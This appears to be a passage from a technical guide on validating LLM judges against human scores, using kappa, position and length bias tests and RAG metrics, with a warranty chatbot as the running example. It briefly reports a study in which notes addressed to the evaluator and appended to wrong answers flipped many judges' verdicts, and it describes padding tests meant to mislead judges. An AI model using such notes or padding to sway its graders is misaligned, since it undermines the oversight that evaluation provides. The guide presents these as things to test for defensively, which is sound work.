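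| All items | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It's a reasonable default, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and 25 items per benchmark is too few to choose a scale for a particular task. Agreement varied far more by task than by scale, ranging from 0.517 to 0.905 even on 0–5. Because raters could use fractions, the study tested the range of the scale, not how many grades it should have. It also didn't test pass/fail.

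Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues compared the scores each model gave on different scales and found an average agreement of 0.958 on MoralChoice but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. A team that moves from a 10-point to a 5-point scale should therefore rescore its old answers instead of halving the old scores.

### One verdict or a checklist

Under the warranty prompt, the judge gives a single verdict on two conditions. With a checklist, it would give a verdict on each, and a script would pass the answer only if it met both. *GreekBarBench* (2025) goes further by giving the judge a separate rubric for each legal exam question, with marked passages that show what to look for.

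Subramanian found that checklists mainly helped weaker judges. Each checklist had six general questions plus three to six written for the specific prompt. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the checklist raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points. For the five strongest models, it was significantly more accurate than a direct choice between two responses in only one case.

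A judge can also choose a type of error and let a script assign the points. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this against scoring from 1 to 5 in 48 comparisons between methods for selecting answers. With scoring from 1 to 5, the judge's systematic errors worked against the method that people favoured in 29 comparisons with one model and 21 with another. With error categories and a fixed table of points, this happened in only 4 comparisons for each model. The shop could use categories such as "wrong duration", "invented cover" and "missing exclusion", and decide how serious each one is.

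### Testing the judge as a measuring instrument

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested several of these choices with a method from exam design. Item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the graded answers take the place of students, and slightly different versions of the judge prompt take the place of exam questions. The model for the score *Y* that prompt version *p* gives to answer *j* is

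P(*Y*ₚⱼ ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

where θⱼ is the answer's underlying quality, βₚₖ is the quality at which the answer has an even chance of scoring at least *k*, and αₚ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. If α is 2 and an answer is one unit above the threshold, the chance is 88%. "Quality" here means quality as this judge sees it, because the model estimates it from the judge's own scores.

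**Phase 1 tests internal consistency** without human scores. Choi and colleagues added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the judge prompt and calculated two statistics. *C*ᵥ measures how much the relationship between scores and estimated quality changes across versions of the prompt, and should be at most 0.10. ρ is a reliability coefficient like the one in classical test theory, and should be at least 0.70.

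None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. When grading whether summaries were factually consistent, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a good *C*ᵥ of 0.07 but a ρ of only 0.55, while GPT-4o had a *C*ᵥ of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.91. The lowest values of ρ, from 0.34 to 0.53, were for a pass/fail question about whether chatbot replies were understandable. Pass/fail scoring may not be the only cause, since ρ was 0.70 to 0.73 for another pass/fail question about whether replies used the supplied facts. Nearly all the replies may have been understandable, which would have left little variation to measure.

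**Phase 2 tests alignment with humans.** It compares the judge's range of estimated quality, from the lowest-scored answers to the highest, with people's range, then measures the distance between the two full distributions. The framework reserves this phase for judges that pass phase 1, because comparing an unstable judge with people would be hard to interpret, but the study reports phase 2 results for all seven judges. The judges' range was wider than people's in nearly every case. On text tasks, estimated quality still generally rose with human scores, so Choi and colleagues recommend rescaling the judge's output. On image tasks it often didn't, and rescaling can't correct a judge that is measuring something different from what people measure.

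They then changed the prompts for grading chatbot replies. Averaging their results over the seven judges and the three criteria that used a graded scale gives:

| Prompt | *C*ᵥ (lower is better) | ρ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3-point scale | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Detailed instructions and written reasoning | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 5-point scale | 0.20 | 0.93 |
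| 7-point scale | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning and 5-point scale | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Written reasoning made Llama 4 Maverick much steadier and GPT-4o-mini much less steady, and these effects cancelled out in the average. Moving from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised ρ, but 7 points raised it no further. Some of that increase is expected because a finer scale carries more information about each answer, and a higher ρ is not evidence of validity.

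### Written reasoning

A judge writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Reasoning helps most when the judge has to work something out. Subramanian found that it raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, which includes maths and coding problems, but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 65.6% to 84.0% on JudgeBench but took a median of 117 seconds per verdict. A reference answer can partly replace reasoning. With one per question, eleven of the decision models reached at least 90.3% on JudgeBench without reasoning.

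Asking an older model to explain its verdict is less dependable. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a prompt that asked for reasoning averaged 71.2%, slightly below the 72.3% for a plain prompt. On the science questions that Lee and colleagues used, asking for reasoning also made GPT-4o more likely to overrule random wrong references, apparently because it argued from its own knowledge. Reasoning helped when the wrong references were plausible. The warranty question needs little reasoning, so a short explanation is mainly useful for staff to read when they disagree with the verdict.

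### One judge or several

As with human raters, averaging several judges reduces only the errors they don't share. In the grading-scale study, the average of all six models agreed with people at 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, compared with 0.816 for the best single model, GPT-4o, and 0.596 for the worst. The gain was much smaller in *Verdict* (2025), where a pipeline that pooled several calls scored 96.44% on a safety test, compared with 96.00% for one GPT-4o call.

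A cheaper arrangement uses a second judge only for difficult cases. Subramanian had a decision model grade every case, then sent those it graded with low confidence to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, sending 17% of cases was enough to match Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, sending 60% of cases gave an accuracy of 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone.

This only works if the first judge has low confidence when it is wrong. Subramanian also ended incorrect responses with a note addressed to the evaluator. For nine of the 14 decision models, the note reversed 17% to 49% of previously correct verdicts. A shop whose assistant repeats customers' words in its answers should test whether such notes change a cheap judge's verdicts before letting it decide most cases.

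## Testing a judge against human scores

A judge prompt can look sensible and still produce bad verdicts, so the team should test it on answers that people have already scored. These should be answers that nobody used while writing the prompt. If the team reworded the rubric until the judge got 50 particular answers right, those 50 can't show how it will do on others. With a fresh set, the team can:

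1. compare the judge's verdicts with the hand scores, using kappa and separate rates for false passes and false fails
2. send identical calls several times and count how often the verdict changes
3. swap the order of the answers, if the judge compares two
4. lengthen some answers without changing what they tell the customer, and see whether the verdicts change
5. run a second judge model, preferably from another developer, on the same answers

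Only the comparison with hand scores can show that the judge is right. The other checks can only expose faults, but most of them don't need hand scores, so the team can run them on thousands of answers.

### Comparing verdicts with hand scores

Suppose staff have passed 240 of the assistant's answers and failed 60. The judge rejects 12 of the good answers and accepts 15 of the bad ones. It agrees with the staff on 91% of answers, with a kappa of 0.71. But like the shop's phrase check, it accepts too many bad answers. Its false pass rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 37%.

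Someone should read all 27 disagreements, because some will be mistakes by the staff. In a 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. The participants called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's explanation may have contained points they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of something false. It is safer for a reviewer to settle each dispute from the shop's documents, without knowing which verdict came from the judge.

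### How 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judge models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used three benchmarks:

- **MT-Bench**, with 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers in which people had preferred one answer or called a tie
- **JudgeBench**, with 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct
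- **RewardBench**, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels, where chance agreement is about one third, 80% to 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

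That arithmetic doesn't work. If chance agreement is one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With two balanced labels, kappa would be 0.70. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%.

Ties explain much of the difference. The agreement figures leave them out, while the kappas only make sense if they include them. With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement. This is very close to what Zheng and colleagues found when they compared GPT-4 with people on MT-Bench and calculated agreement both ways. The kappas below follow from their figures:

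| GPT-4 compared with people | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties counted | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

Correcting for chance accounts for 15 points of the fall from 0.85 to 0.49, and counting ties accounts for the other 21. The split is similar for the 21 newer judges. Their average gap on MT-Bench is 38.6 points, of which the chance correction explains about 17 if the two answers in a pair win equally often. RewardBench has no human ties, and the average gap there is only 10.4 points, close to the 8.8 expected from the chance correction.

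Most of GPT-4's disagreements with people were about whether a pair was a tie. In one set of 1,343 votes, the published percentages imply about 457 disagreements, and in about 328 of them one verdict was a tie and the other was not. Some of the ties were not real, because Zheng and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) tested its judge against native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on roughly 100 comparisons per language, and found kappas of 0.63 to 0.66. When neither the judge nor the speakers called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. They differed on the other 7% to 12%, so the paper goes slightly too far when it concludes that the disagreement is confined to ties.

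Norman and colleagues are right to recommend reporting kappa next to raw agreement, but both figures should treat ties the same way. A shop that only wants to know which of two versions customers would prefer can leave ties out, as long as it reports how many it dropped (36% in the set of 1,343 votes). If the shop wants to know whether an update made any difference, it should count ties, because a judge that picks a winner in every pair will find improvements that people don't notice.

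### Why the best judge changes with the benchmark

Several judges moved a long way in the ranking from one benchmark to another. The table gives kappas and ranks for seven of the 21:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.88 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3rd) | 0.55 (13th) | 0.83 (12th) |
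| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.77 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7th) | 0.61 (9th) | 0.88 (5th) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.83 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.62 (21st) |

Ranks on MT-Bench mean little because the judges' scores are so close, with only 0.06 separating 2nd place from 17th. One likely reason is that people don't agree much about these answers. In the 2023 data, they agreed with each other on 63% to 67% of comparisons with ties counted, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.50. Most of the judges are already near that level, so the stronger ones have little room to score higher.

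On JudgeBench, where a judge has to work out which of two answers is correct, kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88, and the differences are much too large to be noise. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer in 66% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. It can apparently recognise the kind of answer that people like without being able to check a solution. The study switched off or restricted the models' reasoning to make them comparable. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 considerably on JudgeBench in Subramanian's tests, so a judge that did badly here might do much better with reasoning switched on.

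Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This is a good way to shorten a list of candidates, especially because stronger models have come out since April 2026. But neither kind of benchmark includes the shop's warranty terms, so the team should use its own hand-scored answers to choose between the remaining candidates.

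### Repeating the same call

A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its words. Developers can make a judge more consistent by setting the temperature to zero, but some variation usually remains. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of the judges three to five times on each item at temperature zero. On average, a single run matched the judge's own majority verdict 96.9% of the time on MT-Bench and 95.0% on JudgeBench. If the shop's judge were equally consistent, between 150 and 250 of 5,000 verdicts would differ from the majority.

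For this test, the team should turn off caching, which stores replies and reuses them when a request is repeated. Otherwise the judge may appear perfectly consistent because it ran only once. Answers whose verdict keeps changing are worth having a person read, since they may be borderline or the rubric may not cover them.

### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two answers should prefer the same one whichever comes first. One measure of this is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Another is *position bias*, which *Reliability without Validity* defines as how far the first position's win rate is from one half. This bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across the 21 judges.

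The two measures can differ a lot, and the repeated calls help to explain why. In this table, the share of identical calls that differ is an estimate based on how often each judge matched its own majority verdict:

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Identical calls differ | Verdict flips after a swap | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | about 1% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 1% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
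| GPT-5.4 | about 7% | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 8% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B was the steadiest judge when the same prompt was repeated, so almost all its flips must come from the order of the answers. A team that compared judges only by repeating calls would have chosen Qwen 3 8B, despite its having one of the worst position biases. Kimi K2.5 flipped on nearly a tenth of pairs when the answers were swapped, but it would have changed about as many verdicts without a swap, and it favoured neither position. Repeating calls and taking a majority vote would make Kimi K2.5 more consistent but would do almost nothing to reduce Qwen 3 8B's flips.

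The order of the answers matters more when the choice is hard. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, flipping on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

Older judges did far worse. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. But Zheng and colleagues generated both answers with the same model, which made some pairs hard even for people to tell apart. The improvement since then is therefore smaller than the difference in raw numbers. They also found that Claude-v1 favoured the name "Assistant A", since its preference for the first answer disappeared when they renamed the assistants.

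To counter position bias, Zheng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice, which doubles the cost. Randomising the order is cheaper, and the bias can then cancel out when averaged over many pairs, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they did not adopt this because consistent verdicts may still be wrong and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

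The order of responses within each test pair also needs shuffling. The standard script for loading RewardBench puts the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first response would agree with people 100% of the time. Kappa would be zero for every judge because the human label never varies. Norman and colleagues expected this to make the benchmark useless, but after they randomised the order, it gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

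### Varying the length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether padding could fool a judge. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23, while GPT-4 preferred it in only 2.

In the 2026 study, by contrast, all 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. This is good evidence that length alone rarely decides a comparison under an ordinary prompt. It doesn't show that padding has stopped working, because the study measured the effect of length on existing answers with a single prompt, whereas the 2023 test created padding designed to mislead. GPT-4 had also mostly resisted the padding in 2023, so part of the contrast depends on which older judges are considered. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues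 still reversed about a third of pairwise verdicts using rewritten answers, some of them padded.

The shop can test its own judge with little effort by taking answers that staff have failed, adding polite filler such as "Thank you for your question, I'm happy to help with that", and counting how many now pass. It should also add filler to good answers, since a judge may fail an answer because the filler isn't in the reference. The filler must contain no promises, because they would change the correct verdict. RAND's Judge Reliability Harness can save some of this work.

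### Trying a second judge

Testing a judge on answers from a second model can reveal a preference that repeated calls and swaps can't detect, such as favouring answers from the judge's own model family. That family may have written better answers, so the judge's scores for each family need to be compared with the hand scores. Suppose a judge passes 84% of answers by a model from its own family, while staff pass 78%. For another developer's model, the judge passes 72% and staff pass 71%. The judge is 6 points too generous to its own family and 1 point too generous to the other, and the 5-point difference looks like favouritism.

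Early evidence on whether judges favour themselves was mixed. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought their data were too limited to settle the question. A more recent check found almost no favouritism. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether models had refused requests to help with research misconduct, where refusing is the better response. GPT-5.5 recorded more refusals than Claude Opus 4.7, by 0.98 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 0.10 points for Anthropic's, so any favouritism was worth about a point at most. But a refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and a judge has more room to favour a familiar style when it scores writing quality.

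If two judges often disagree, at least one is unreliable, and the answers they disagree about are worth reading. Even judges that agree may be making the same mistake. The two judges in *SciIntBench* matched on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.94, but human judgement provided stronger evidence that they were right.

### One success and two disappointing results

Three studies from 2026 compared recent judges with people on very different tasks. Each used its own statistics, so the figures can be compared along a row but not down a column:

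| Task | Verdict | People with each other | Judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to help with research misconduct | Refused or complied | Kappa 0.85 to 0.89 | Kappa 0.86 to 0.87 |
| Legal reasoning about human rights cases | Score from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.09 | Correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Proposals for AI safety research | Better of two | 77% (estimated) | 60% for the best model |

Meguimtsop and colleagues sent 1,350 prompts to 16 models. Some prompts openly asked for research misconduct such as fabricating data, some disguised the request, and some were harmless. Three people scored a sample of 1,000 responses. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human consensus with kappas of 0.857 and 0.868. A consensus is easier to match than one person, so comparing the judges with individual raters is fairer. The judges agreed with individual raters about as well as the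 raters agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.92 compared with 0.85 to 0.89.

The rubric helped greatly to make this possible, because a judge could apply it using only the prompt and the response. A response counted as compliance if it assisted with the request, rationalised it or gave useful guidance for carrying it out, and as a refusal if it declined to assist at any level.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compared its reasoning with the court's and scored how comprehensive each of four legal steps was. The model judges agreed with one another much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their scores correlated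 only weakly with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The human scores are too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. Most of them were 4 or 5, and 87% of the students' scores were within one point of each other, so there was little variation to agree on. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students' scores has a reliability of about 0.23. By the standard formulas of classical test theory, a perfect scorer would then correlate with that average at about 0.48, and a fourth student at about 0.14. This calculation is rough and mixes different statistics, but it suggests that judges with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 did no worse than another student would have.

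In the same study, the judges matched the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a legal step was present at all. This result is weaker than it seems, because the students found the steps present about 98% of the time, so a script that always answered "present" would have done just as well.

The judges were more useful for comparing prompts than for scoring individual answers. GPT-5.4 had answered with no guidance on legal reasoning, with an expert's instructions, or with instructions it had derived from the court's official guide. Students and judges both ranked the expert's instructions first and no guidance last, with a gap of 0.50 points for the students and 0.52 for the judges. Averaging over many answers had removed much of the noise that made individual scores hard to match.

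In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed with one another on 53% of choices, hardly better than chance. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and gave scores at least 2 points apart out of 5.

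Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of these choices. The other models ranged down to about 41%. The human figure of 77% is an estimate from 85 of the pairs, based on sampled scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the label. Often a different person scored each proposal in a pair. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the order of the models below it means little.

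Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The models did poorly partly because they judged proposals on how well they answered the question. The rubric instructed raters not to focus on this, but the models' explanations often relied on it. Of the 92 pairs, 18 contain two proposals written in response to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of these 18, when guessing would get 50%. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a team should break down a judge's errors by type of case before giving up on it. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved the models' stated probabilities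 by up to 25 percentage points.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes each. They might therefore have chosen differently after a week of reading, and a model that disagrees with them could be right. The benchmark measures how well models predict experts' quick judgements, which is still useful to a team that wants to replace those judgements.

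### What separates the tasks

People agreed about refusals because the rubric settled most cases and they could see the evidence. Much of the evidence needed to judge the proposals didn't exist yet. When Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Only 17% came from one person misreading the proposal. A clearer rubric could settle how to weigh novelty, but a judge would still have to predict whether an experiment will work.

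The problem with the court cases was instead that the answers varied too little in quality. The students and the automated judges had a good reference, because they could read the court's own reasoning. But GPT-5.4's answers were nearly all good, so the students had to distinguish a 4 from a 5. A team in this position should add some clearly worse answers to the test or ask more specific questions before concluding anything about the judge.

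Low agreement can therefore have at least three causes: the judge is wrong, the people are inconsistent, or the answers are too similar to tell apart. To tell which, the team needs scores from at least two people on the same answers. If the people agree with each other but not with the judge, as on the research proposals after discussion and filtering, the judge is probably wrong. If the people disagree with each other, a better judge won't help until they agree.

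Some of the shop's questions are like the refusals. Staff can compare an answer's duration and promises with the policy, and they will rarely disagree. It is harder to judge whether the assistant should have mentioned an exclusion that the customer didn't ask about, because that depends on what the customer is likely to do next. A judge that passes the test on the first kind of question may fail it on the second, so the team should calculate kappa and the error rates separately for each.

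## Using the ready-made metrics in evaluation toolkits

A team that doesn't want to write its own judge can install a toolkit whose metrics come with prompts and formulas. Most of these metrics are LLM judges, so they can make the same mistakes as a judge the team writes itself, and they need the same comparison with human scores. The team also has to check what each metric measures, because a score called "faithfulness" or "context precision" may not measure what its name suggests.

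Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik all supply metrics for RAG systems. Brabant sorts such metrics into three groups:

- **Retrieval metrics** score the passages that the search step found. Context precision, context recall and claim recall belong here.
- **Generation metrics**, such as faithfulness, score how the assistant used those passages.
- **Overall metrics** score the answer itself. They range from correctness and relevance to Opik's moderation metric, which looks for harmful content.

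### Faithfulness

The steps on Ragas' *Faithfulness* page are short. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, then checks whether each claim can be inferred from the retrieved passages. The score is

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose the search step finds only the sentence "The warranty lasts two years" and misses the page of exclusions. The answer "The warranty lasts two years and covers accidental damage" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim, so it scores 0.5. The same error lowers the score less in a longer answer. An answer with nine supported claims and the same false promise scores 0.9, although it misleads the customer just as badly.

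DeepEval uses the same ratio but counts claims differently. According to its *Faithfulness* page, a claim is truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved passages. "The warranty lasts two years" does not contradict cover for accidental damage, so the answer scores 1.0 under this rule. The FAQ on the same page gives the stricter rule that a claim missing from the passages counts as unfaithful even if it is true. A team can run this example to find out which rule its judge applies.

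The pass mark matters as much as the rule. Ragas returns a number and leaves the team to set the pass mark. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so the false promise about accidental damage passes under either rule. Its strict mode passes only a perfect score, which suits a shop that can't accept one false promise in ten.

### Answer relevancy

Answer relevancy works backwards from the answer. In the method on Ragas' *Response Relevancy* page, a language model writes three questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of these questions and the embedding of the customer's question:

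answer relevancy = (1/*N*) Σ cos(generated question *i*, customer's question), summed over *i* = 1 … *N*

This calculation uses neither the documents nor a reference answer. "The warranty lasts two years" and "The warranty lasts five years" both generate the question "How long is the warranty?", so they should score almost the same. Adding the promise about accidental damage will probably lower the score, because the generated questions will also ask about cover, but adding a true and useful sentence about free return postage would lower it too.

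The scores have no obvious pass mark. In an example from Ragas, someone asks when the first Super Bowl was and gets the correct date in a single sentence. That answer scores 0.917, so a team with a pass mark of 0.95 would reject it.

Some versions of the response relevancy metric score a refusal to answer as irrelevant. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies its instructions from Ragas, a model generates questions from the answer and flags whether the answer is noncommittal. If it does so for every question, the score is set to zero. An assistant that correctly says "I don't know" when the documents don't contain the answer could therefore get the lowest score.

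### Context precision, context recall and claim recall

Context precision measures whether the search step put the useful passages first. A judge marks each passage as relevant or not, by comparing it with the reference answer. The formula on Ragas' *Context Precision* page is

context precision = Σ (precision@*k* × *v*ₖ) / number of relevant passages, summed over positions *k*

where *v*ₖ is 1 if passage *k* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and precision@*k* is the share of the first *k* passages that are relevant. Suppose the search returns four passages and only the first and fourth are relevant. Precision is 1/1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth, so the score is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Irrelevant passages after the last relevant one cost nothing. One relevant passage followed by four irrelevant ones gets full marks.

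Full marks can appear as 0.9999999999 in the output, so a script that tests for exactly 1 would report a failure.

Context recall measures whether the search step found everything it needed. In the version on Ragas' *Context Recall* page, a model splits the reference answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages:

context recall = reference claims supported by the passages / all reference claims

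If the reference answer is "The warranty lasts two years and excludes accidental damage" and the passages contain only the duration, context recall is 0.5.

In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call the same ratio **claim recall**. They used Llama 3 70B both to extract the claims and to check them. They also calculated the precision, recall and F1 of each answer against the reference, counting claims instead of words.

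Better retrieval scores don't guarantee much better answers. When Ru and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, but answer F1 rose only from 51.7% to 53.4%.

### A faithful answer from an outdated leaflet

Suppose the shop has cut its warranty from five years to two, but the old leaflet is still in the document store. A customer asks how long the warranty is, the search step finds the leaflet, and the assistant answers, "The warranty lasts five years." The leaflet supports the answer's only claim, so faithfulness is 1.0 even though the answer is wrong.

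The table shows the scores a judge should give if it makes no mistakes. In the last column, the search step also finds the current terms but ranks them below the leaflet, and the assistant still says five years.

| Metric | Needs a reference answer | Leaflet only | Leaflet, then current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, if one supporting passage is enough | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, if no passage may contradict the claim | no | 1.0 | 0.0 |
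| Answer relevancy | no | high | high |
| Context precision, judged against the assistant's answer | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context precision, judged against the reference | yes | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Context recall or claim recall | yes | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| RAGChecker's precision and recall | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the search step finds only the leaflet, the wrong answer gets full or high marks from every metric that works without a reference. The metrics that use the reference detect the error and help locate it. A claim recall of 0 suggests a fault in the search step or the documents, while a claim recall of 1 with a wrong answer means that the assistant had the right terms and didn't use them.

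This kind of error is common in published results. Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. In the best system, which used GPT-4, 38% of the claims in the answers didn't match the reference. About 85% of those claims came from the retrieved passages, so a faithfulness metric would have scored them as faithful. With the same search step, Mixtral was more faithful than GPT-4 (95.2% against 92.9%) but less precise (53.1% against 62.0%), so a team that chose by faithfulness would have picked the system with more errors. Some of the claims counted as errors may be true details that the reference left out. GPT-4 also helped write many of the reference answers, which may have favoured it.

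A reference answer can reveal an error in the old leaflet only if someone wrote it from another source. Toolkits can generate questions and reference answers from a team's own documents, which saves a lot of work. Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, did this for a Vietnamese news chatbot, using the same 50 articles that the chatbot searched. This can reveal mistakes that the chatbot introduces itself. But if the shop generated a reference from the old leaflet, the reference would repeat the figure of five years, and all the metrics in the "leaflet only" column would give high scores.

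### The test at Orange

Brabant compared metrics from all four toolkits with human scores at Orange, the French telecommunications company. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about 479 business documents and supplied reference answers with the passages that supported them. The documents did not answer 15 of the questions, and the correct response to these was to say that. One RAG system answered all 96, using GPT-3.5 and the five passages that its search step ranked highest.

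Two employees scored each answer from 1 to 5. A factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail got 5, an incorrect answer got 2 and an off-topic answer got 1. The employees' scores correlated at 0.85, and Brabant compared the metrics with the average of the two scores. He took 0.85 as an estimate of the best a metric could do, but this is too low. By the formulas Uto used for essay scores, a perfect metric would correlate with this average at about 0.96, and a third employee at about 0.88.

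RAGChecker's overall metrics, especially recall, agreed well with the human scores, and so, surprisingly, did METEOR. The four faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with them, which Brabant had expected because these metrics don't use the reference answer. This is a good reason not to use faithfulness as a measure of overall quality, but the metrics may still have detected unsupported claims, which neither employee scored separately. If GPT-3.5 nearly always stuck to the passages, faithfulness would also have varied too little to correlate strongly with anything.

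The retrieval metrics gave a stranger result. RAGChecker's claim recall doesn't look at the assistant's answer, yet it correlated with the human scores of those answers at close to 0.7. With 96 answers, a correlation of 0.7 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.79. The calculation converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3) and converts both results back. Here *z* is 0.867 and the margin is 0.203.

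Brabant also measured retrieval directly, as the share of words in the employees' marked passages that the search step had found. This correlated with the human scores at only 0.35, with an interval of about 0.16 to 0.51, so chance is unlikely to explain why the correlation is lower than claim recall's. He doubts that claim recall correlates so well only because it measures retrieval. It may also reflect how hard the question is, or how easily the assistant can extract the answer from the passages. The word share may also be a worse measure of retrieval, since it gives no credit when the search step finds the same fact in a different document.

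### Why one system is not enough

Data from a single system can't separate these explanations. Brabant's imagined metric that measures only how hard each question is would do well in such a test and still be useless for comparing systems. The problem affects the choice between metrics too. These invented scores are for three versions of the shop's assistant, A, B and C:

| Question | People (A, B, C) | Metric 1 (A, B, C) | Metric 2 (A, B, C) |
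|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5, 4, 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Medium | 4, 3, 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |

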